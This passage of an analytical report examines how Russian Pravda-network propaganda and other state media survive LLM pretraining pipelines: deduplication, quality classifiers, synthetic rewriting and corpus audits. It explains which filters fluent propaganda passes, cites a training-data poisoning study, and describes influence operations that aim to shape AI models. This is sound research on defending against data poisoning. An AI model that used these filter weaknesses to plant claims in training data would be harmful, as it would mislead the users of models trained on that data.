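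This experiment has two limitations as evidence about propaganda. The benchmarks test common sense and general knowledge, so they would not detect a change in how a model answers questions about the war in Ukraine. The test models were also trained on only a small part of the corpus. In a simulation with 100 identical snapshots, Penedo and colleagues found that a sample of a billion tokens contains almost no repeated documents, whereas in a sample of a trillion most documents occur several times, up to eight. A model trained on the full corpus would be trained on copies from different snapshots far more often than the test models were. FineWeb's developers had good reasons for their choice, but they didn't test how repeated claims affect a model.

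FineWeb's developers also think that clusters of about the size of the 97 Pravda copies are better left alone when the copies are spread across snapshots. Of the 17 captures of RT's article on supposed biological laboratories, FineWeb would keep one from each snapshot in which they occur.

### Repeating documents that had many copies

For languages other than English, the same team instead deduplicated all snapshots together within each language (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025, *FineWeb2*). They used the same 14 bands of 8 and recorded how many pages had been in each cluster. They then used these counts to give each surviving page a weight, which is the number of times it is repeated in training. They call this step rehydration.

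Giving a document more weight because it has more copies could reward mass copying. An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues, which the FineWeb2 paper describes, would certainly do so. It repeats a document with 2 to 5 copies three times, and the number of repeats rises in steps to ten for a document with over 1,000 copies. A propagandist could raise a text's weight by publishing it more often.

Penedo and colleagues rejected that scheme because they found that the most-copied documents were generally of lower quality. They based their weights on the share of pages of each cluster size that their later quality filters removed. The size with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, any size with a removal rate above the overall average gets 1, and the rest fall in between. In French, removal rates were above average for pages with no duplicates and for the most heavily copied pages. Most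 other languages they checked show the same pattern, though the cluster sizes at which the trend changes depend on the size of the language's corpus.

A text with an extreme number of copies therefore gains nothing from rehydration. But the Pravda network makes at most a few dozen copies of each article in any one language, not hundreds of thousands, plus whatever repeat captures the archive holds. Ordinary agency reports that many newspapers reprint probably have clusters of similar size. The weight depends only on cluster size, so a propaganda article that passes the filters gets the same weight as an agency report with the same number of copies. The method guards against spam but could still give moderately copied texts extra weight, up to ten repeats. FineWeb2 stops in April 2024, before most of the network's growth, so the concern applies mainly to newer corpora built the same way.

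*Gaperon* adopts FineWeb2's weights for its French and English models. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, gives documents from larger clusters proportionally higher weights but caps the weights for very large clusters, which its developers regard as a sign of spam. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) goes further and keeps a document only if near-duplicates of it occur in at least two existing datasets, on the theory that passing each dataset's filters is independent evidence of quality. This evidence is less independent than it seems, since most such datasets start from Common Crawl. An article copied to many sites also has more chances to appear in two of them than an article published once.

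None of these projects reports how its weights affect political content. FineWeb2's public metadata includes the cluster sizes, so anyone could check this for FineWeb2 by comparing the weights of pages from known propaganda domains with the weights of pages from other news sites.

### Deduplicating by meaning

MinHash cannot detect a good paraphrase, so some developers add a step that compares meaning. In SemDeDup, the best-known method, a language model converts each document into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The program sorts the embeddings into groups, compares the documents within each group, and removes those whose embeddings are closer than a set threshold. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which presents a model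 for the manufacturing industry, applied MinHash and then SemDeDup to the relevant part of FineWeb and removed about 80 per cent of it. Some of the removed text was duplicated between snapshots, and FineWeb had left those duplicates in.

Li and colleagues used a similar method on a much larger scale for CuraWeb, an English corpus of 2 trillion tokens. MinHash reduced their 23.3 billion filtered documents to 8 billion, and comparing the remaining documents by meaning removed another 19 per cent, leaving 6.4 billion. Many of the documents removed in this second step had the same structure but different details, such as salary calculators for each US state. Some groups of these near-copies contained hundreds of thousands of pages that MinHash had missed. Daily reports on the war that repeat the same sentences with new place names and figures would follow the same pattern.

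Texts on the same subject have similar embeddings even if they are not duplicates. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of documents and found that 37.5 per cent of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.99 were false matches, as were 85 per cent of those between 0.90 and 0.92. They therefore give each match from 2 points for a weak match to 8 for the strongest, and remove a document only if its total exceeds 10. This lowers the false match rate for the closest pairs to 28 per cent. Because one match is never enough, a text with a single reworded copy stays in the corpus, while a text with dozens is likely to be removed, so the method is roughly suited to mass-produced paraphrases. However, it could also remove some refutations, because a fact-check that restates a false claim to refute it may have an embedding close to that of the original. Li and colleagues don't test this.

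CuraWeb covers only English, and no open corpus released in 2025 or 2026 appears to deduplicate by meaning across languages. Doing so would remove text from languages that already have too little. A Finnish translation of an English encyclopedia article, for example, repeats the article's content but is also good Finnish text. However, keeping translations also means keeping every translation of a Pravda article.

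A large model may treat those translations as repetition. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 English texts into Chinese, French and German and calculated how training on each version would change a model's weights. In weak models, the changes from a text and its translation were no more alike in direction than those from two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, the directions were increasingly similar. This evidence is indirect, because Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise translations and used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. But if the finding holds, the network's translations would reinforce one another in the models that most people use.

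Deduplication removes copies of a text but not different texts that make the same claim. Suppose the network posts an RT article about biological laboratories on dozens of sites, along with three Telegram posts that make the same allegation in different words. It then translates all four into 40 languages. A perfect MinHash step would still leave four texts in each language, or 160 pages. In a corpus built like FineWeb, those pages would remain in every snapshot that contains them.

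## Quality filters: what they measure and how propaganda scores

Deduplication leaves at least one copy of nearly every text, so a Pravda article that remains must also pass the filters that assess each page on its own. Some developers run these filters before deduplication, but the order makes little difference to a single page.

### Addresses, languages and simple rules

General blocklists such as UT1, which the University of Toulouse maintains, mainly target adult, spam and malicious sites. Penedo and colleagues used a blocklist to keep adult content out of FineWeb. Pravda sites aren't in these categories, so their pages pass the blocklist unless the developer adds a list of propaganda sites.

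Language detection also removes few propaganda pages. A small program estimates the probability that a text is in a given language, and FineWeb keeps pages with an English probability of at least 0.65. Clumsy machine translation passes because it consists of English words. If a site translates only its menus and leaves the article in Russian, the page fails the English test, but a multilingual corpus would file it under Russian.

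Rules on length and symbols remove more. FineWeb uses the rules of MassiveText, the dataset behind DeepMind's Gopher model. They drop pages with fewer than 50 words, pages with more than one hash sign per ten words, and pages without at least two very common words such as "the" or "of". Many reposted Telegram messages fail on length alone, while a full agency report easily passes all three tests. But a 35-word message can pass the length test if text extraction leaves 15 words of the site's template around it.

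Penedo and colleagues added three rules of their own, which they found by comparing more than 50 statistics from a better and a worse version of the same snapshot. The rules remove a page if at most 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 per cent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22 per cent of the tokens.

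Suppose extraction leaves four short template lines on every Pravda page, such as a date and the name of a Telegram channel. A one-paragraph post then has five lines, 80 per cent of them short, so the third rule removes it. An agency report of eight paragraphs has twelve lines, a third of them short, so the rule keeps it. The network copies a lot from Telegram, so these rules could remove a good part of its output if many of the posts are that short.

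### Predictable wording

CCNet, the software behind the CC-100 corpus, measures how predictable a page's wording is to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. If the model gives the N words of a page the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the page's perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a language model assigns each word of an article a probability of 1 in 200, the article's perplexity is 200. Low perplexity means that the text resembles Wikipedia's prose, and CC-100 keeps only pages with low perplexity.

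If a translation program turns a minister's name into "the Column", and the model gives that word a probability of one in a million, the perplexity of the whole article rises only to about 206. Ten such errors would raise it to about 266. The filter therefore removes garbled pages but not a readable translation with a few absurd mistakes. Agency reports are also already fairly close to Wikipedia's style, since they use full sentences in the third person.

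### DCLM's top tenth

Most recent English corpora rely on classifiers trained on examples. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes the filter for DCLM, a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens. Its developers trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half a random sample of web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. The developers kept only the 10 per cent of pages that the classifier scored highest.

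They chose these examples by training 7-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text and testing them on 22 tasks. The chosen examples led to a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 34.7 when they came from pages shared on Reddit.

The classifier uses fastText, which in effect adds up a weight for each word or short phrase. Replacing "Russia bombed the hospital" with "Ukraine bombed the hospital" in a 300-word article hardly changes the score, because nearly all the words are the same.

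An ordinary Pravda report on a drone strike doesn't look much like an answer to a question, so it probably falls outside the top tenth. An article that explains in plain language why sanctions supposedly hurt Europe more than Russia is more likely to be kept. DCLM contains no Pravda pages because its source text ends before 2023, but other developers have reused the classifier on newer text.

### FineWeb-Edu's school test

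FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on how useful they would be for teaching up to "grade school" level. They then trained the classifier, a much smaller model, to predict these scores and kept the pages it scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of FineWeb.

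Under its instructions, Llama gives a page one point for some basic information on an educational topic, a second for material that touches on education but may be superficial or disorganised, and a third for coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula. A machine-translated report on a German factory closure would probably get one or two points. A well-organised history of Crimea could get three or four, even if it were false, because none of the five criteria concerns accuracy. Llama might still give a lower score to a page that it recognised as false, but its instructions don't require this, and the small model that copies its scores has much less knowledge for recognising falsehoods.

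### Nemotron-CC's three chances

Filters this strict leave too little text for the longest training runs. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents Nvidia's alternative, an English corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens built with a combination of three classifiers. One is DCLM's, and the other two are educational classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's, trained on scores from two other large models.

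Each classifier ranks all the pages and divides them into 20 groups of about equal size, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. If a propaganda article gets 5 and 6 from the educational classifiers but 16 from DCLM's, its final score is 16.

The three classifiers seem to disagree often, so a page that scores poorly on one can still do well on another. In the finished corpus, the top group (group 19) holds 12.6 per cent of the original text, measured in tokens. If the classifiers always agreed, 5 per cent of pages would reach that group on at least one of them, and if they were unrelated, 14 per cent would (1 − 0.95³).

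Su and colleagues then trained a partly finished model on the text of each group and used the benchmark results to sort the groups into five quality levels. The five levels add up to the corpus's full 4.4 trillion tokens of original text, so low-scoring pages stay in the corpus, though developers can choose to use less of the lower levels. High-scoring pages also skip the rule-based filters, because Su and colleagues found that the filters had removed 18 per cent of the high-quality text.

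A corpus built like Nemotron-CC could therefore keep a full-length Pravda article that DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's cut-off would exclude. The article would most likely fall in the medium level, which holds 46 per cent of the text. Nemotron-CC itself stops in July 2024, when Common Crawl had collected almost nothing from the English Pravda site. Applying the same method to newer snapshots would have a larger effect.

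### When a model rewrites the page

Nemotron-CC also includes 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Su and colleagues made most of it by having a language model, Mistral NeMo 12B, rewrite pages from the lowest and highest quality levels. They left pages from the medium levels unchanged.

To reduce noise and errors in low-level pages, the program splits each page into segments of a few hundred words, the model rewrites each segment in the style of Wikipedia, and the program joins the results. This turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion.

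Machine translation leaves errors of this kind, so rewriting probably removes many of them. A model would easily change "BRIKS" to "BRICS" and untangle awkward sentences, although it might not correct "the Column" to "Catherine Colonna". But Su and colleagues required the model to preserve factual information and details such as numbers, so an invented casualty figure would stay in the text. The false claim would then be in clean English, and a search of the finished corpus for exact sentences or typical translation errors would miss it.

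The model rewrites high-level pages more extensively, in up to five forms: a Wikipedia-style text, questions with answers, a condensed passage, a summary of the page's knowledge, and a list of key facts. It produced about 3.4 new tokens for every original token. If a propaganda article reached this level, a model could be trained on the original and several restatements, including questions with the false claim as the answer.

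Rewriting a page can also move it across a filter's cut-off. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and Nemotron-CC's two educational classifiers.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted at a cut-off of 3 |
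|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6–7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral scores) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron scores) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Style therefore affects the score, but it doesn't guarantee that a page passes the filter. The average page still scores far below 3 after rewriting. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a rewrite that removes clutter makes the text easier to read.

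Part of the problem comes from the large models that provide the training scores. Master's students who rated 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria scored them 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked these pages from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

### Newer filters and other languages

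Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 model, combines most of these methods. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reproduces its blocklists, rules on length, symbols and repetition, English test and fastText quality classifier. The study then tests text that an attacker might insert into web pages, and finds that 5.5 per cent of such text captured by a crawler passed all the filters.

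If Pravda pages passed at the same rate, about 2,200 of the 40,000 captures from the English site would remain, before any deduplication. This estimate is rough because the study concerns text inserted into web pages, whereas the Pravda network controls its whole pages and can publish complete articles. Dolma 3's quality cut-off also depends on the page's topic. A political article doesn't have to reach the same score as a chemistry lesson, so such a filter may keep more news, and more propaganda, than one with a single cut-off.

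Classifiers are also used for languages other than English. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that the multilingual model EuroLLM uses one. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a fastText filter for Arabic whose good examples include SANAD, a collection of news articles, because its text is curated and linguistically consistent. This is nearly the opposite of DCLM's choice. A filter trained on Arabic news should give high scores to anything written like Arabic news, including fluent propaganda.

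Such filters can also be unreliable. When the Tahakom team compared three Arabic classifiers, two had high accuracy on one test set but correctly identified none of its high-quality texts. A classifier can get this result by rejecting everything if most of the test pages are low quality. Whether a propaganda page in a smaller language gets through may therefore depend heavily on which filter a developer uses.

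### Do the scores follow accuracy?

The most direct test is of an older filter, the classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3, released in 2020. It compared web pages with books, Wikipedia and pages shared on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and used it to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable.

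They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the two groups at any cut-off. With this many articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about two percentage points, so reliable and unreliable outlets would have had nearly the same share of articles accepted whatever cut-off a developer chose.

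Topic and style mattered much more. Among opinion pieces from American school newspapers, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling a text's length added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" took away 5. The Pravda network copies long, impersonal articles about politics from news agencies, and these have the features that this filter scored highly.

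The fact-checkers rated outlets, not articles, and an unreliable outlet also publishes plenty of accurate reports, which would narrow any gap between reliable and unreliable outlets. The filter's good examples also included a lot of mainstream news, which the good examples for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu do not specifically include, so the result can't be applied directly to current classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested current classifiers, but for style, not accuracy. Repeating the older test would take little work, since the DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC classifiers are all public and could be run on the same articles or on archived Pravda pages.

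*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that classifier filters improve models by removing noise, rather than by selecting text similar to the good examples, as is commonly thought. A well-written false report isn't noise in this sense, which is another reason not to expect much from these scores against propaganda.

Developers who choose filters by benchmark results also have little incentive to filter by origin. *DataComp-LM* tested keeping only the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked pages link to them. The resulting model scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 without the filter and 30.2 with the fastText classifier. PageRank is only a crude measure of a source's standing, however.

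A classifier built to detect propaganda can do much better, at least under test conditions. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) reports that language models trained for this task told propaganda from regular news with 99.7 per cent accuracy, but cautions that such high accuracy may not hold on other datasets. In a French sample, human annotators labelled about 70 per cent of the propaganda articles as subjective. They labelled 60 per cent as descriptive, against nearly 90 per cent of mainstream articles, so the two kinds do differ in style. A plain TASS report that the Pravda network copies word for word would be harder to classify. If the error rate did hold, the filter would wrongly discard about 0.3 per cent of ordinary news, far less than the 90 per cent that DCLM's filter discards.

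### Most news fails the educational test

A strict educational filter probably discards most news, and most propaganda along with it, so the points above may matter less where one is used. The average FineWeb page scores 1.19, while FineWeb-Edu requires 3, and a daily report on the war is not school material. Of the filters discussed here, FineWeb-Edu's is probably the hardest for an ordinary Pravda article to pass.

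However, the filter still keeps pages about politics. When Penedo and colleagues compared the topics of 50,000 pages from FineWeb with those of 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu, "History, Culture, Politics" was among the topics whose share grew most after filtering, while business and entertainment shrank. The pages in this category are probably background texts more than daily news. A propagandist's account of how the war began would belong to the same category.

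The filter also discards accurate news. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 accurate articles about a battle and 100 false ones, and the filter keeps 5 per cent of each. The model is then trained on 50 accurate articles and 5 false ones. The filter has removed most of the propaganda, but propaganda still makes up the same share of the articles about the battle.

Developers of large models can't rely on such strict filters alone. Su and colleagues built Nemotron-CC because a training run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat FineWeb-Edu or DCLM many times. The largest models therefore need text that a strict filter would discard, including news.

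### Encyclopedia clones and false think tanks

A propagandist could adapt by publishing text that resembles an encyclopedia or a policy report. The leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, the Kremlin contractor behind the German imitation of Wikipedia, resemble this approach. According to VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reporters at Delfi Estonia obtained the files and shared them with other media. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers consider the files genuine. Bloomberg also used domain records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed.

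An English translation of one planning file, *Projects 2026*, is on the website of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of the Kremlin. Its figures are the agency's own and nobody has verified them. The file lists the German site, which it calls a "knowledge base", and an Armenian one of over 50,000 pages. For each, staff are to edit 100 articles a month, promote them in search engines, and "train" six AI platforms on them, with a target of 500 a month. Watson's report of 500 edited articles a month may come from a misreading of that target. The agency can't control when companies train their models, so a monthly target for "training" probably means feeding articles to chatbots in conversation, or something similar.

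The encyclopedia clones have the style that quality filters favor, but deduplication and crawl limits reduce how many of their pages reach the training data. A page copied from Wikipedia is a near-duplicate of the original, even after an editor has changed a passage, so deduplication would usually keep only one of the two. The crawler's 2022 limits also allow only 1,000 pages per crawl from a new domain. After a year of work, 1,200 of the German site's 200,000 pages would contain edits, so a random sample of 1,000 pages would include about six edited ones. Such sites can also disappear quickly. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia that were registered in January 2026 and suspended by their internet provider in June.

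The fake think tanks are better suited to getting into training data. The plan is for four sites, in English, German, French and Spanish, each with 50 reworked summaries of reports by respected institutes and eight original texts a month. One site, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and added the conclusion that Europe faces a political and economic crisis. Baker and Bengani say the original contains no such conclusion. A reworded summary is unlikely to match the original in deduplication, and a sober policy text probably scores better than a translated Telegram post.

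A marketing firm working for the Israeli government has used the same method as Russia's contractors. It created the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy", a fake American think tank that published more than 100 reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants (Orr Bueno, 2026, *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*).

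The Russian plan amounts to about 2,800 texts a year, as many as the Pravda network publishes in less than seven hours. But each think tank's site would publish about 700 texts a year, which is below the crawler's limit even for a new domain. Common Crawl could therefore collect nearly everything the think tanks publish, whereas it collects only a small share of the English Pravda site.

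## Audits of filtered corpora: what survived

We can estimate which pages survive a filter from its published settings, but only a search of the finished corpus can confirm the estimate. An auditor can count the pages that come from listed domains, or the pages that share long passages with known propaganda. Researchers have used both methods on open corpora and found a great deal of state media, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the Pravda network's pages in a filtered corpus.

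The older method is to search a corpus by web address. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) applied it to C4, which was built from a single 2019 snapshot, and found surprisingly large amounts of text from patents and US military websites. Ahmed et al. (2025) searched Common Crawl for 326 Chinese government and state media domains and found 325 of them, according to a machine-written summary published by Lantern. This result is weaker than it sounds because one page per domain would be enough to produce it, and the pages had not yet been filtered.

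### State media in FineWeb

Li and colleagues extracted a dataset, WorldStateMedia, from two filtered corpora. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates media companies by funding, ownership and governance, and editorial control. A language model proposed web addresses for each company's newspapers, channels and agencies, and the researchers checked them by hand. This gave them 1,183 addresses from 173 countries. They extracted every page with a matching address from English FineWeb, which runs to mid-2025, and from FineWeb2, which covers other languages and ends in 2024.

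Li and colleagues found 118 million articles, 79 million of them in English. When they kept only one copy per web address, 21 million English articles and 37 million in other languages remained. An English article occurs 3.8 times on average and an article in another language only 1.05 times, because the developers deduplicated across snapshots only for FineWeb2, which covers the other languages. Of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses that Li and colleagues checked, 59 per cent were identical, and the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout. The total of 58 million counts web addresses, so a report that two outlets published counts twice.

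Russian state outlets supplied 8.26 million of the English pages, more than the state outlets of any other country except the United States. Li and colleagues analysed about 216,000 different English articles from Russian outlets more closely. RT had published 49 per cent of them, TASS 23 per cent and Sputnik 20 per cent. FineWeb therefore contains many of the originals that the Pravda network copies. If Russian pages repeat at the average English rate, the 8.26 million pages contain about 2.2 million different articles. That is more than 50 times the 40,000 unfiltered captures that DFRLab counted from the English Pravda site.

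The audit also gives some idea of what these articles contain. Li and colleagues used language models to extract factual statements from Russian and Ukrainian state media, and sorted the statements by topic. In English, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99 per cent of the statements on most topics related to Crimea. The balance was much more even in the two countries' own languages. Russian statements typically describe Crimea as "rejoining" Russia, while Ukrainian ones describe Russia as annexing it. The English imbalance is mostly due to volume, since the Russian collection was about 50 times larger than the Ukrainian one. The comparison also leaves out private newspapers and Wikipedia, which carry most of the English text about Crimea that a model would learn from.

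Li and colleagues then tested what happens when a model looks up such articles while answering questions about disputed territories. In 8 of 16 settings, the model's English answers agreed less often with Wikipedia than they did without retrieval, and in 2 they agreed more often. The test covered only retrieval, so we can't infer from it how training on the same articles would affect a model.

An audit of a finished corpus also can't measure how much the filters removed, because it has no count from before filtering. Hagar and Bandy's page statistics for Common Crawl could provide one. Dividing the number of RT pages in one FineWeb snapshot by the number in the matching Common Crawl snapshot would give RT's survival rate, and the same calculation for Reuters or the BBC would show whether the filters remove RT's pages at a different rate. No one seems to have made this comparison.

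### Independent broadcasters leave the crawl

State media's share of pages in English FineWeb rose from 0.36 per cent in 2013 to 0.6 per cent in early 2017, then fell to 0.19 per cent by 2025. Li and colleagues divide the outlets into controlled ones and editorially independent ones, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025.

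On its own, the second pair of figures looks like a surge of propaganda. Multiplying the shares gives a different picture:

| Share of all English pages in FineWeb | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets made up only slightly more of the corpus in 2025 than in 2013, and less than half their early 2017 share of about 0.39 per cent. Independent broadcasters changed more, almost disappearing from the corpus. There were about 1.6 independent pages for every controlled page in 2013, but only one for every 16 controlled pages in 2025.

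Li and colleagues attribute the recent drop to independent publishers blocking web crawlers, because these outlets' page counts fell several-fold while those of controlled outlets changed far less. This is plausible, since a publisher can leave Common Crawl by editing robots.txt. About three quarters of the independent English pages come from outlets in four countries (the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada), so decisions by a few large broadcasters could account for most of the drop. Differences in funding may also contribute. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models* that state-owned outlets often have no paywall, because they haven't faced the financial pressure that has weakened news media in democracies.

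However, Li and colleagues infer the blocking from page counts and do not report checking any outlet's robots.txt file. They place the sharp climb in the controlled share between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their figures for individual snapshots show an earlier rise, from about 70 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 80 per cent by mid-2024. A second rise, to 91 per cent, followed in spring 2025. Archived copies of the broadcasters' robots.txt files would show whether the blocking coincided with these rises.

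An earlier jump in the same data is a reason for caution. Between two successive snapshots in late summer 2016, the controlled share rose from 36 to 60 per cent. Publishers are unlikely to have changed their output that much in about a month, so Common Crawl had probably changed how it chose pages. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may affect their trends.

The word "controlled" also covers much more than propaganda from hostile governments. Russia and China together account for only about 13 per cent of all English state media pages. The controlled group includes Al Jazeera and Singapore's state outlets, as well as Voice of America and Radio Free Europe. The last two belong to the US Agency for Global Media, which State Media Monitor moved from the independent to the controlled group in 2025. *State Run Media*, an earlier version of the outlet list, still lists the agency as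 independent in 2024. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 per cent, so the trend doesn't depend on this decision.

The loss of independent pages could affect a model's answers on a contested topic as much as added propaganda. If a snapshot contains ten accurate reports on a battle and two false ones, and a publisher withdraws eight of the accurate reports, the false share rises from a sixth to half without any new propaganda. We don't know how much this has happened for news in general, because WorldStateMedia leaves out private newspapers. Li and colleagues note that state media's share of news would be more informative than its share of all pages, but they don't calculate it.

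### Where state media are a large share

The shares vary enormously by language. This selection comes from Li and colleagues' figures for FineWeb2:

| Language | All pages | Share from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
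| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

State media can account for a large share of a language's pages with little text. They supply about 30,000 Uyghur pages, which is more than a sixth of the Uyghur corpus because that corpus is so small. They supply about 7 million Russian pages, but these are only 1 per cent of the Russian total because so many other people write in Russian online.

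A high share doesn't always indicate propaganda either. In Norwegian Nynorsk, all the state media pages come from independent outlets. The Uyghur figure probably combines pages from opposing governments' outlets, because the outlet list includes Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster whose Uyghur service reports critically on China. About 40 per cent of the Uyghur state media pages, and nearly as many of the Belarusian ones, have no control label.

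These figures measure what the corpus contains, not how much of it a developer uses. Giving Uyghur a higher mixture weight would increase state media's influence on the model's Uyghur without changing state media's share of the Uyghur text.

### What a list of official outlets leaves out

The released WorldStateMedia data almost certainly can't be used to count Pravda pages. Li and colleagues extracted pages only from the outlets on their list, so a search of their dataset for news-pravda.com would most likely return nothing, however many of its pages FineWeb contains.

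The Pravda network is unlikely to be on such a list. State Media Monitor's assessors need to know who owns and funds an outlet and who controls its editorial decisions, and a covert aggregator doesn't publish this information. The list is also organised by media company, and its *State and Public Media in Eurasia* (2026) has only 18 Russian entries, far fewer than the Pravda network has sites. State Media Monitor updates the database only once a year, too slowly to keep up with the network's new domains. Li and colleagues matched pages against current addresses, so even official outlets that have changed domains may be missing from the older snapshots.

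FineWeb itself would be a better place to look. It records the address of each page, which made Li and colleagues' dataset possible, so anyone could run the same search with DFRLab's list of Pravda domains. The English version they used ends while the English Pravda site was still growing in Common Crawl, so a full count will need newer snapshots.

Hagar and Bandy have published the web addresses of the pages in C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX in a common format, so searching these corpora for a domain takes little computing. All three predate June 2023, when the first Pravda sites began publishing, but the lists would be useful for counting the network's older sites, such as those named after Ukrainian towns. Nobody appears to have done this count.

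Even a complete list of Pravda domains would miss copies of the same text on other sites.

### Finding state text by its wording

Waight and colleagues solved this problem for Chinese propaganda by comparing texts instead of addresses. They study what they call state-coordinated media, news text that the state scripts or curates, whichever outlet prints it. Their collection contains 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers printed on the central government's orders, based on government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

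They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus whose developers had already cleaned and deduplicated it. Their measure is the cosine similarity of five-word sequences. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, this is

shared sequences / √(sequences in the first document × sequences in the second)

Two documents count as a match if their similarity is at least 0.2. For example, a web page and a scripted article of 300 words each have 296 five-word sequences apiece. They match if they share 60 of those sequences, which is the number in a single common passage of 64 words. A 3,000-word page that contains the whole scripted article also matches, with a similarity of 0.31.

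Deduplication would leave both of these pages in the corpus. The two documents in the first example have a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, and FineWeb's MinHash settings would match fewer than one in a million such pairs. Waight and colleagues' method can therefore find partial copies that deduplication keeps.

There were matches in more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather had rates close to the overall figure.

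Waight and colleagues checked the matched documents against a list of 3,383 Chinese news websites, but only 12.2 per cent came from a known government or news domain. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, supplied 4,059. The top ten sites together supplied about 0.7 per cent of all matches and included the websites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. A blocklist of known government and news domains would have left about 88 per cent of the matched documents in the corpus.

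Going by web address, Li and colleagues attribute 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2 to state media, an eighth of the rate that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two audits used different corpora and definitions, so the ratio is only a rough comparison. But we would expect a gap in this direction if official text spreads mainly through other people's websites.

Waight and colleagues also found that 1.65 per cent of the Chinese documents have a government or court web address. Most of these are not among the matched documents, which make up almost the same share. The two groups together account for roughly 3 per cent of the Chinese documents.

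### How to read the 24 per cent

A page can match without reprinting propaganda, and most matched pages are not exact copies of a scripted article. Waight and colleagues think the more common cause of a match is that standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. A company's report on its party committee meeting, for example, may share long passages with a government script even though the state didn't write the report. A critical article that quotes a long section of a speech by Xi Jinping can also match.

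The highest rates also depend on the keywords. To count as a document about a Central Committee plenum, for example, a page must contain the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session". People who use all three in one text are often writing officially. A casual forum post about the same meeting might use none of them and so be left out of the comparison. The 24 per cent figure is therefore the upper end of a range for formal political text, not the state's share of all Chinese-language writing about politics.

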